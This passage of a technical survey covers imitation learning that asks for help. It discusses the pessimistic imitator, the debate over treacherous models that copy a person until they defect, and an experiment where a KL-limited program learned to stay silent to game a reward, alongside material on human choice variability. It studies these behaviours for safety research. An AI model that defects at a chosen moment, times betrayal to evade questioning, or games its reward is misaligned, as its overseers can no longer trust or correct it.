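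For K models with equal prior weights, a calculation with squared Hellinger distance does improve it. A wrong model can be in the top set only while the observed choices are at least α times as likely under it as under the true policy. At step t, the square root of this likelihood ratio falls on average by a fraction r_t H²/2, where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the wrong model's prediction and the true policy's. The root starts at 1 and can't be negative, so its expected falls add up to at most 1. It is at least √α whenever the wrong model is in the top set, so for each wrong model the sum of r_t H² over those steps is at most 2/√α on average.

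The probability of asking is at most the sum of the wrong models' total variation distances from the true policy, and hence at most the sum of their Hellinger distances. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, r_t² is then at most K − 1 times the sum of the squared distances. Multiplying by r_t and adding over all steps gives a limit of

2(K − 1)²/√α.

| | Theorem's limit | Hellinger limit | Approximate sum of r_t³ |
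|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, α = 0.01 | 120 million | 20 | 2.3 |
| Travel agency, α = 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | at most 487 |

The second limit is close to the actual number of questions for two models but still far too high for the travel agency. This is because it counts questions separately for each wrong model, although one answer from the agent is evidence against a large share of the 531,441 models at once.

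Similarly, Cohen and colleagues point out that if the imitator asks on each of its first steps, the true policy's posterior weight can serve as a new prior weight w. This weight nearly doubles whenever half the models confidently predict the wrong action, but it hardly grows if only one model errs at each step, as in the example of the 1,023 clients with one possible exception each.

Choosing α is the other practical difficulty, because it requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for making one. If α is larger than w, the second theorem guarantees nothing. Making α too small does less harm than the theorem implies. For the travel agency, α = 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ would have been small enough for δ = 0.05. Reducing it to 10⁻¹⁴ multiplies L by about 10²¹ but only doubles the number of answers needed to rule out a wrong probability, from about 70 to 140.

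The third weakness is the assumption of realizability, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often infeasible because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. If every model in the top set gives a harmful action a higher probability than the person does, the minimum of those probabilities is also higher than the person's. They think it plausible that the imitator would still keep bad events rare if the best available model does, but they prove nothing about the case where realizability fails.

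### The dispute over the number of questions

Michael Cohen presented the imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The inner alignment problem is that training may produce a model that behaves well at first and later pursues goals nobody intended. For the imitator, the danger is a treacherous model, which predicts the person correctly for a long time and then gives a harmful action a high probability.

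The minimum rule handles a single treacherous model well. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a post from the same year, describes the general method as a consensus algorithm that acts only when a set of leading hypotheses agree and otherwise asks for feedback. If at least one leading hypothesis is both accurate and harmless, a harmful one can only agree with it or block the output. The post notes that people sometimes call this algorithm KWIK learning, although KWIK is the name of the learning setting. Cohen and colleagues' minimum rule settles how closely the hypotheses must agree, which the post leaves open.

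The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that blocking could require the imitator to ask an enormous number of questions. He imagined N hypotheses about a person, only one of them correct, and a series of N decisions that could each be catastrophic. If the bad hypotheses can turn harmful at moments the imitator can't foresee, it may have to ask roughly N times. Cohen agreed that the method could do no better in this case, and added that the proven bound was even higher.

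Cohen and Christiano disagreed about whether such cases matter. Cohen found the worst case "pretty preposterous", because most wrong models would fail on the first observations. Many would fail together, so the number of questions would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano accepted this for incompetent models but argued that a competent treacherous model would almost never err before its chosen moment. The number of questions would then depend on the ratio of such models' prior weight to that of the correct model. Christiano thought that if models take a trillion bits to describe, the correct one might easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. If the number of questions grows linearly with that ratio, this could mean about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, questions.

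Cohen gave three replies.

- A treacherous model has to work out what the person would do and also decide when to betray. The part that predicts the person should be simpler than the whole, and so should have more prior weight. Christiano answered that a part is not always simpler. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, and the long program is then part of the short one.
- Some moments are better for betrayal than others, so many treacherous models would choose the same one, and a single question would expose them all. Christiano answered that a competent model would avoid a moment when the imitator was likely to ask. Cohen compared the models to firms that compete away their own profits: each might still choose the crowded moment, although all would do better by spreading out.
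- The number of questions depends on how many treacherous models outweigh the correct one, rather than on how heavy each is. One question is enough to interrupt a single model, even if it has a thousand times the correct model's weight.

None of these replies is a theorem, and the first two depend on which models are in the set. The third follows from how the imitator works, but it helps only if the weight on treacherous models is concentrated in a few of them.

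Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a different rule with a lower query count. It assumes two possible actions, models that each predict one definite action, a lower limit w on the correct model's prior weight, and an upper limit b on the combined weight of all malign models. The learner adds up the prior weight of the surviving models behind each action and asks unless the totals differ by more than b. If they do, it takes the action with the larger total, since the malign models could not have changed which total was larger.

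Christiano agreed that this settled the question for deterministic people, with a number of queries that depends on b/w, and expected the number to be of order (b/w)² for people who choose at random. But he thought b/w could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen was less sure that extending the result to random choices would be easy, because probabilities that shrink to zero can still have an infinite sum, which is also the reason for the limit on cubes.

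Cohen has continued to defend imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six published arguments, including one by Christiano, that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each is flawed.

### Later uses of the pessimistic imitator

Developers can also use an imitator to restrain a reward-seeking program. They often train a language model to earn reward while limiting its KL divergence from a base policy, usually a model trained to predict human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ordinary Bayesian imitator makes a poor base policy. It must give some probability to actions the person would never take, because the data don't yet rule them out, and the reward-seeking program can exploit this.

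Suppose the person never takes action C and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only about 0.01. If a program copies the imitator exactly, the divergence from the program to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the program to the person is infinite.

Their main theorem extends this to new situations. A broad enough set of models includes some that copy the person until a particular new event occurs and seek maximum reward from then on. These models fit the data from before the event as well as the true model does, so that data never reduces their weight relative to it. If the switch adds only a few bits to a model's description, a program can start seeking reward after the event with only a small, one-time increase in KL divergence.

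They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as both the base policy and a simulated student. The program played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its KL divergence from the base policy over a whole conversation was limited to 10 or 20 units. With a limit of 20, it learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 10, it did this less consistently. Even a limit of 10 would allow the program to always do something that the base policy does in about one in 22,000 conversations. In 88.7% of comparisons, GPT-3.5 preferred the base policy's conversations to those of the program with a limit of 20.

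The experiment supports the claim that a program can turn an imitator towards simple, inhuman behaviour with little penalty. It doesn't test the more worrying part of the theory, that behaviour close to maximum reward is simple.

As a remedy, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator defined by the 2022 minimum rule as the base policy. Its probabilities never exceed the person's while the true policy is in the top set. Lowering the base probabilities can only raise the program's KL divergence from them, so a program that stays within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is also within that divergence of the person. If the person would never take an action, the program can't take it either. If no action is permitted, the program has to ask for help.

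They could not test this remedy, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for a large model. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might replace the top set, but are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. The collection would need to include every important kind of model that fits the data. Their paper also repeats the 2022 limit on the cubes without improving it.

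*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) also lets the learner ask for help, but changes the goal. Each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. It should eventually do almost as well as a mentor, while asking on a shrinking share of steps. The learner has to be about as safe as the mentor, whereas Cohen and colleagues' imitator also has to reproduce how often the person picks each harmless option.

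Asking may also help when realizability fails, a case the five theorems do not cover. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) compares language models that learn from a fixed set of an expert's answers with models that can query the expert during training. It finds that when the expert's policy lies outside the learner's class, querying has an advantage separate from the familiar one of preventing errors from accumulating. One common form of training with queries minimizes the KL divergence with the learner's distribution as the first argument, as in the fourth theorem.

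## When the person is not a fixed random source

The counts for coins, dice and regression are based on the assumption that a person's choices in a given situation are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. But people remember their earlier choices, change over time, react to things the learner can't see, and may behave differently when a machine asks them. Most of these behaviors change how many observations a learner needs, and some make a KWIK guarantee impossible.

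### How people choose when a question comes back

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) repeated the same questions to the same people in two ways. Eighty students in Los Angeles chose between pairs of lotteries whose payoffs depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In the first part, each of ten questions appeared three times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, seven of the questions appeared three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. Only one randomly selected round from the two parts counted for payment, so nobody could build a portfolio by choosing different lotteries in different rounds.

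In the first part, 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one repeated question, and in the later part 71% did. Almost all the variation was on four "hard" questions, in which neither lottery was clearly better. In one of them, the first lottery paid 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens and the second paid 19, 32, 38 or 86, so their expected values were equal. On this question, 51% of the students changed their answers when the repetitions were far apart and 38% did when they came in a row. On the questions with a clearly better option, no more than 6% did.

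We can also use these figures to calculate how often people reverse themselves. If three answers to a two-option question aren't all the same, exactly two of the three pairs of answers differ. On average, 46% of students varied their answers to a hard question when the repetitions were far apart, so two answers by the same student to the same hard question differed about 30% of the time. This is close to the 29% in *Experience and rationality under risk*. Two answers from the 70/30 person would differ 42% of the time.

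Closeness in expected value didn't explain the variation. Two lotteries differed by only half a token in expected value, but one paid at least as much as the other on every roll. Only 6% of students varied their choice between them. A logistic model whose only feature is the difference in expected value would predict more variation for this pair than for hard questions with gaps of five to seven tokens.

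Much of the variation seems to be deliberate. The students could sometimes pay one token (five cents) to have a computer flip a coin to choose the lottery, and 29% did so at least once. Of those who changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row, 79% reported doing so on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that mistakes or changing moods should produce little variation when a question is repeated immediately, yet 61% of the students varied their answers in both parts. They acknowledge that their data can't rule out tastes that shift from one question to the next. In shorter experiments, half of the subjects varied their answers when the stakes were ten times higher, as did 34% when choosing between payments at different times and 42% when dividing money among participants.

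Later researchers agree that people often mix their choices but disagree about why. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects randomize on each line of a list in which one option stayed the same and the other varied. Most subjects randomized on most questions, over ranges of values that the paper calls "very large". *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) surveys similar findings for lotteries, games, payments over time and choices that affect others, and reports that the desire to randomize is correlated across these domains. But Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations for why people choose mixtures, and attributes most of these choices to ordinary randomness. A real preference for mixing, or an inability to rank the options, accounted for a small share of the observations.

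### Dependence between choices

Why a person's choices vary matters to a learner because very different sequences can have the same overall frequencies. Suppose the person picks A with probability p overall, and each choice depends only on the one before it. Let ρ be the correlation between neighbouring choices, with A recorded as 1 and B as 0. Then the probability of A is p + ρ(1 − p) after an A and p(1 − ρ) after a B.

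The correlation between choices k steps apart is then ρᵏ. For large m, adding these correlations to the variance of the average gives

(p(1 − p)/m)(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (p(1 − p)/m) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

This is the variance that m(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent choices would have, a number called the effective sample size. The table applies the formula to a person who picks A 70% of the time overall.

| ρ | Probability of A after A | Probability of A after B | Effective size of 185 choices | Choices worth 185 independent ones |
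|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tends to repeat) | 85% | 35% | 62 | 555 |
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 185 | 185 |
| −1/3 (tends to alternate) | 60% | 93% | 370 | 93 |

A learner that treats choices as independent and stops after 185 has too little evidence about a person who tends to repeat them. By the normal approximation, its estimate of the overall frequency is off by more than 0.1 about 9% of the time, compared with 0.3% for independent choices.

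Even a perfect estimate of the overall frequency can be the wrong prediction. After a B, the repeating person picks A 35% of the time, so predicting the overall 70% is off by 0.35. The learner can fix this by including the previous choice in the input and learning two coins, one for each previous choice. The draws for each coin are independent again, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each coin needs 220 observations, so the KWIK bound is 440.

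People who hedge have longer patterns. Suppose someone who expects to be asked a question three times always picks A twice and B once, in random order. The frequency of A is then 2/3 in every set of three, so a learner that knew the counts were the same in every set could learn the frequency from one set. But an imitator that picks A independently with probability 2/3 each time produces two As and one B only 44% of the time. Its total variation distance from the person over three choices is 0.56, even though it gives each choice, considered alone, the right probability.

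Dependence can also mislead someone trying to infer what a person wants. In *Repeated Choice*, Lu and Saito model a person who chooses both today's consumption and tomorrow's set of options, knowing that their tastes will change. They show that ignoring the connection between periods can bias estimates of the person's attitude to risk, and give a numerical example in which the bias may be large.

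### Drift

If a person's probabilities change gradually, their old choices reflect slightly different probabilities from the current ones. A learner can average only the last m choices. Increasing m makes the estimate less noisy but more out of date.

Suppose the probability of A moves steadily by v from each choice to the next. The oldest choice in the window is out of date by about vm, so the average has a bias of about vm/2. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require every draw to have the same probability, so with probability at least 1 − δ the noise is at most c/√m, where c = √(ln(2/δ)/2). The total error is therefore at most about

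vm/2 + c/√m.

Its derivative with respect to m is v/2 − c/(2m^(3/2)), which is zero at m = (c/v)^(2/3). The smallest guaranteed error is then

(3/2)(c²v)^(1/3).

At δ = 0.05, c is 1.36. If the probability moves ten percentage points in 100 choices, v is 0.001, the best window is 123 choices, and the guaranteed error is 0.18. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, v must be at most about 0.00016, or one percentage point every 62 choices. At that rate, the best window is 415 choices. Halving the error to 0.05 would require the drift to be eight times slower, because the error depends on the cube root of v.

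If the drift is known to be linear, the learner can fit a line instead of taking an average. This removes the bias but roughly doubles the standard deviation of the estimate of the current probability, so the learner needs about four times as many observations to reach the same noise level. The probability can't keep rising or falling along a line forever, because it must stay between 0 and 1.

The larger problem arises once the learner starts predicting, because under the KWIK protocol it observes no outcome when it predicts. Abernethy and colleagues call this feature crucial to their method for choosing advertisements, which consults the learner about many advertisements but gets the result of only the one it shows. An imitator, however, will not notice if the person's probabilities drift while it is predicting. At v = 0.00016, even an estimate that was exactly right can be off by 0.1 after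 625 more occasions.

An imitator can stay accurate only if it keeps asking the person. If it asks on a fraction f of occasions, the probability moves by v/f between observations. By the formula, keeping the error to 0.1 then requires f of about 6,200v. If the person's probability drifts by one percentage point every 620 occasions, the imitator must ask on about 10% of occasions for as long as the drift continues. The number of deferrals then grows in proportion to the length of the run, so there is no KWIK bound.

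### Hidden context

A person can also look random because the learner can't see part of the situation. Suppose someone picks A 90% of the time when in a hurry and 40% of the time otherwise, and is in a hurry on 60% of occasions. Overall, they pick A 70% of the time. If hurry occurs independently on each occasion, their choices are like flips of a 70/30 coin to a learner that can't see the hurry, and 185 observations are enough.

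If the learner can see whether the person is in a hurry, the correct predictions become 90% and 40%, so the old prediction of 70% is off by 20 percentage points in one case and 30 in the other. The count also rises, from 185 to 440, because the learner now has two probabilities to estimate. Each further yes-or-no feature at least doubles the count if the learner treats every combination separately.

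Adding a missing feature can also lower the number of observations needed, if the feature explains the choices completely. The person who always picks A on weekdays and B at weekends is an example. A learner that can see the day needs 36 matching choices on weekdays and 36 at weekends to rule out exceptions more frequent than 10% in either group, with a total failure probability of 0.05. It therefore needs 72 observations instead of the 185 it would need without seeing the day, and its predictions are far more useful.

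Hidden contexts often last for several choices, which makes the choices dependent. Suppose hurried spells last 25 choices on average and calm ones about 17. The correlation between neighbouring choices is only 0.26, but it fades by only 10% with each further step because the spells are long. It therefore takes 6.1 choices to match one independent choice, and the 185 observations are worth about 30 independent ones. The formula for simple dependence would give 1.7 instead of 6.1, because it applies when the correlation between choices k steps apart is ρᵏ, where ρ is the correlation between neighbours.

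A long run of observations still doesn't help if the mix of contexts changes between learning and acting. If the learner asks only in the mornings, when the person is always in a hurry, it learns that the person chooses A with probability 90%. On a calm evening, that estimate is 50 percentage points too high.

### The effect of being asked

A deferral shows what a person chooses when a machine asks, but the goal may be to reproduce what they would choose alone. If someone picks A 70% of the time when asked and 60% of the time when alone, more deferrals will only bring the estimate closer to 70%.

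A learner can allow for this if it knows that the two probabilities differ by at most some gap g. It then has to estimate the asked-for probability to within ε − g, which takes

ln(2/δ)/(2(ε − g)²)

observations. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a gap of 0.05 raises the count from 185 to 738. If g is 0.1 or more, no number of observations is enough. Recordings of the person's unprompted work would help to estimate g.

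The 2017 lottery experiment gives indirect evidence that how people are asked affects whether they vary their answers. Of the 80 students, 18 varied their answers when the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, but never when they came in a row with a warning. The two parts differed in both spacing and warning, and always came in the same order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spacing or of warning. The experiment also didn't include a program that imitated the students.

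Still, a coin learner's first 185 deferrals could resemble the announced repetitions, since a person who keeps getting the same request will soon expect the next one. Someone who hedges might then spread their answers more evenly than if the situation arose once a month. Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks on only some steps once its models partly agree, so its questions are more spread out.

### When the true policy is outside the class

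Memory, drift or hidden context can put a person's true policy outside the learner's hypothesis class. A standard KWIK learner must still stop deferring in that case, but its predictions have no error bound.

For example, suppose someone picks A 90% of the time when exactly one of two facts is true, and 10% of the time otherwise. A linear model with one weight for each fact and a constant can't represent this rule. If the four combinations of facts are equally common, its best fit is 50% for all of them, so a linear learner eventually predicts 50% and is off by 0.4 in each case. Treating each combination as a separate coin would take 1,016 observations and estimate every probability to within 0.1.

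Szita and Szepesvári developed agnostic KWIK learning for such cases. It allows the learner an error that depends on how well the best hypothesis fits. They showed that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, as in the standard framework.

A simple rule for the case with K hypotheses and no noise shows how a relaxed guarantee can work. Let D be the largest error of the best hypothesis on any input.

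1. After each deferral, the learner removes every hypothesis whose prediction was more than D from the observed output. The best hypothesis always survives.
2. If the remaining predictions lie within 2D of one another, the learner commits to the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. The midpoint is within D of the best hypothesis, which is within D of the truth, so the error is at most 2D.
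3. Otherwise the learner defers. No output can be within D of both the highest and the lowest prediction, so at least one hypothesis goes.

The learner defers at most K − 1 times, as in the realizable case, but its predictions are accurate only to within 2D. It also has to know D in advance, because it could remove the best hypothesis if it used a value that was too small. In the example with two facts, D is 0.4, so the predictions are guaranteed only to be within 0.8 of the truth, which barely constrains a probability. Random choices also make the first step harder, because the learner can't tell from one choice which predictions are more than D from the truth.

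The relaxed guarantee can also require a very large number of "I don't know" answers for larger classes. For example, with linear functions of 2,000 features, there are more than 400 million inputs of length 1 that are all nearly perpendicular, with the dot product of any two between −0.2 and 0.2. For each of these inputs, some linear function equals 1 there and lies between −0.2 and 0.2 at all the others.

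Suppose the true function is zero at all these inputs, except that it may equal 1 at a single one. The function is then always within D = 0.2 of some linear function. A learner allowed an error of 2D + 0.05 = 0.45 still has to defer on every new input, because the output there could be 0 or 1 and no prediction is within 0.45 of both. The zeros it has seen elsewhere don't rule out either value. It may therefore defer more than 400 million times. If the true function were exactly linear, 2,000 deferrals would be enough.

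A learner could instead accept a few mistakes. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) studies yes-or-no functions that differ from some hypothesis in the class on at most l inputs. If the learner may make fewer than l mistakes, an adversary can force it to defer any number of times, even if the class contains only one hypothesis, because the exceptions could come at any point. A KWIK learner may make no mistakes, so an adversary can do this to it even when only one exception is possible.

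If the learner may make k mistakes, with k at least l, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that it makes a mistake or defers at most e(k + 1)K^(1/(k+1−l)) times. With K = 1,000 hypotheses and l = 3 exceptions, this bound is about 10,900 if the learner may make three mistakes, but only 163 if it may make five. Their results cover fixed outputs, not random choices, but they fit a person with a clear rule and a few exceptions well.

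Other guarantees apply to the learner's average performance. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) uses regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best rule in the class. It describes KWIK as a special case in which a wrong prediction has infinite loss, provided the learner sees the label every time. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) proves a bound on the extra loss of programs that learn a model of a system and use it to plan. The bound depends on the average error of the best available model plus an estimation error that typically shrinks as 1/√m with m samples, so with enough data only the model's error matters.

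Their limit also grows with the mismatch between the situations in the data and those the program later reaches. Ross and Bagnell reduce this mismatch by repeatedly running the current policy, collecting new data and updating the model, a method they tested on simulated helicopter aerobatics. An imitator that asks for help in the situations it meets gets some of the same benefit. But a limit on average loss still permits large errors in rare situations, and the KWIK guarantee was meant to exclude such errors.

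### Policies that depend on the whole history

Another response is to enlarge the class of models until one of them describes the person. Cohen and colleagues allow policies that depend on the whole history, so their theorems don't require independent choices, fixed probabilities or a finite number of states. Such policies can represent a person who avoids repeating the last restaurant as easily as one who chooses afresh each time. A model can also include a persistent mood and infer it from earlier choices.

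The history records who chose each action, so a model can describe a person who reacts to being asked too often. The comparison with a person who makes every choice still requires the fairness condition, because the imitator's data include only what the person does when asked.

Cohen and colleagues still assume realizability, but in theory the set of policies can be very broad. In one of their examples, the set contains every policy that a program can compute in time proportional to the length of its input, and the prior weight halves for each extra bit of program. They note that the weights depend on the programming language and that there is no clear way to choose the language.

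A broader set of policies gives each one less prior weight. Each of the 531,441 models in the travel agency simulation consists of 12 probabilities. If each probability could also depend on whether the last answer to the same decision for that client was yes or no, there would be 24 probabilities and about 280 billion models. The evidence needed to identify the probabilities would only roughly double, but with equal prior weights the proven limit on asking would rise by a factor of about 10²³.

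Drift lengthens a model in a similar way. A program could describe a change of taste by naming the step at which it occurs, which takes 15 bits in a run of 32,768 steps. Each such change divides the program's prior weight by 32,768, and describing the new tastes reduces it further. If there are many changes, the program could use fewer bits by treating them as random. Its predictions would then be averages over the tastes the person might now have, and would become accurate for the person's current tastes only after enough new choices.

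## How closely language models reproduce the spread of human choices

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, based on the text before it. It can therefore act as a history-dependent model of a person, and researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents and participants in psychology experiments. How much of the variety in human answers a model reproduces depends on how developers trained it and how researchers get answers from it.

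### What training rewards

Developers first train a language model on human text with log loss. For each piece of text, the loss is −ln Q, where Q is the probability the model gave to what the writer wrote next. If people continue a passage according to a distribution P, the average loss is the entropy of P plus the KL divergence from P to the model's distribution. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so the average loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals P.

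Later training usually rewards good answers instead. A simple reward is 1 if the model's answer matches a recorded human answer and 0 otherwise. The table compares the two goals for the 70/30 person.

| Model's probability of A | Average log loss | Average exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.70 |

Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the split in human choices, but an exact-match reward keeps rising until the model always picks the most common choice. Exact-match rewards therefore work against matching the human distribution, as Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*.

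Limiting the KL divergence from the original model slows the narrowing but doesn't prevent it. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If answer A earns one more point of reward than answer B, a model that started at 70% A and 30% B moves to 94.5% A at β = 0.5 and to 99.998% A at β = 0.1.

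Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the narrowing in OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They told each version to pick an option with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. The total variation distance between its picks and those probabilities, averaged over five sets of probabilities, was 0.236 for the original model. It rose to 0.321 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after training on automatically checked rewards. With 200 picks per set, chance could explain the last rise, but not the overall rise from 0.236 to 0.442.

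More training does not by itself cause the problem. The original version of another model, Qwen2.5, scored 0.203. A version with extra training, mainly on code, did slightly better at 0.168, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.540. The problem can also arise without rewards, since Mistral-7B's score worsened from 0.20 to 0.45 after what its developers describe as fine-tuning on examples only. This is probably because such examples show one good answer to each request, so minimizing log loss on them fits the model to a much narrower distribution than that of human text.

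### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to pick A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it picked A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. On some targets, the model's log odds for one option were 14, or more than a million to one. Temperature is a setting that divides the log odds, so restoring a 70/30 split from there would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available was 2.

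The same bias appears in a model's probabilities before it picks anything. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9. OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% of its probability on one digit. The total variation distance between its probabilities and a uniform distribution was 0.65, compared with 0.11 for the model before its later training.

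Gu and colleagues also told newer models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability. If the patrol does this, an attacker who knows how often each server is inspected should succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each inspected one server so rarely that such an attacker would succeed 99.9% of the time.

An imitator can avoid this problem by having the model write out its probabilities and then drawing the action with an ordinary random number generator. Only the accuracy of the written probabilities then matters. Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models can also convert a supplied random number into a draw from a given distribution, although this can fail when the conversion is complicated.

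Training can partly correct the fault in the model itself. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) have a model answer the same request 64 times. They score each answer by subtracting its frequency among the other 63 from its target probability and doubling the result. With a 70/30 target, if 60 answers are A and four are B, each A scores −0.47 and each B scores 0.50, so training makes B more likely. If all 64 are A, training doesn't change the model, because it uses only differences in score within the group and every answer has the same score.

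The researchers measure excess total variation, which is the model's total variation distance minus the distance that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. On types of distribution absent from training, the median excess fell from 0.589 to 0.376 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, they trained on stated opinion distributions from different countries, and the excess on new questions of that kind fell to 0.04 or less.

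### Comparisons with human answers

No one gives the model the distribution of real human choices, so it has to predict it. The widest recent test is *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 258 published experiments on commonsense reasoning to 50 models dating from April 2024 to April 2026. For multiple-choice questions, it used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each of two distributions with their average. For sliders, it measured how far probability would have to move along the scale to make two distributions match. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

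| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| One random half of the participants against the other | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Uniform guess | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The best models have closed most of the gap between guessing and human data on text, but very little of it on video. These figures use distributions the models wrote out. When the researchers sampled answers instead, GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%. Gemini's median distance on text rose from 0.11 to 0.29, which is no better than a uniform guess. Part of that rise comes from having only ten samples per question. With five equally likely options, even a perfect sampler's ten answers would have an average total variation distance of 0.24 from the true distribution.

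*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, combines 20 datasets and bases its scores on total variation. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than a uniform guess. Among 45 models, all older than the best in CogGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.8, so its average error was about 59% of a uniform guess's. Ten models scored below zero. Scores also fell when a model had to simulate a specific group instead of the whole population, and they fell most for groups defined by religious practice.

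In SimBench, Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. On questions where people mostly agree, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and became a loss once the entropy of people's answers passed about 80% of its maximum. The 70/30 person's choices are above that point, at 88%. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the researchers read probabilities directly from the original models but had the tuned models write theirs out.

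Other researchers train models on human choices directly. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They computed the training log loss only on the people's choices, not on the instructions. On participants left out of training, Centaur's average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialized psychological models.

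We can't tell from the loss of 0.44 how close Centaur is to the true distributions, because the loss includes the unknown entropy of the choices. Even a perfect model of the 70/30 person would have a loss of 0.61. But the entropy is the same for every model, so it cancels when we subtract one model's loss from another's. Centaur's average KL divergence from the participants is therefore 0.14 lower than Llama's.

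Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole games, feeding its own choices back in as input. In a task with two slot machines, its scores averaged 54.1 with a standard deviation of 2.89, compared with 52.8 and 2.90 for people. Centaur's advantage is less clear on unfamiliar material. It scored 8.5 on SimBench, above the original Llama but below the instruction-tuned version's 16.6. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes successors trained on other material, such as Socrates, which uses large social science surveys.

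Survey data can also train much smaller models. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on OpinionQA, a collection of questions from the Pew Research Center's US surveys. On new questions, the model's average Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the options are, was 0.13. The original model's average was 0.22, or 0.17 with the best single temperature, so overconfidence did not account for all of its error. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) used 3,362 questions and reduced the gap between models and people by up to 46%.

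### How precisely the human distribution is known

The recorded human frequencies that benchmarks use as the truth are themselves estimates. The formula for the number of observations needed with N options, solved for ε, gives a bound on their error. The table shows this bound for one question with five options, assuming independent respondents.

| Human answers | Total variation error, 95% limit | Average error if all options are equally likely |
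|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Some reported differences exceed these limits. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew questions as 100 different people with realistic demographic profiles. The resulting distributions were on average 0.46 from the survey results, while a distribution the model wrote out in one call was 0.22 away. This difference of 0.24 exceeds the limit even for 100 human answers. Varying the wording and the order of the options between calls reduced the 0.46 to 0.36, and this difference of 0.10 exceeds the limit for 1,000 answers but not for 100.

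Jo's second dataset comes from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people an open question such as what people read besides books. Fine-tuning reduced the average distance on new questions from 0.74 to 0.67. This reduction of 0.07 is well below the possible error in the human distribution for a single question, which is up to 0.18 with five possible answers and higher with more.

The average improvement on *Family Feud* is nevertheless real, because it covers about 7,000 test questions and chance errors in the human data largely cancel over that many. But averaging can't remove the apparent distance between a perfect model and the human data. If each question has 100 human answers and five equally likely options, a model that matched the true distributions exactly would still appear to be 0.08 away on average, however many questions the benchmark contained.

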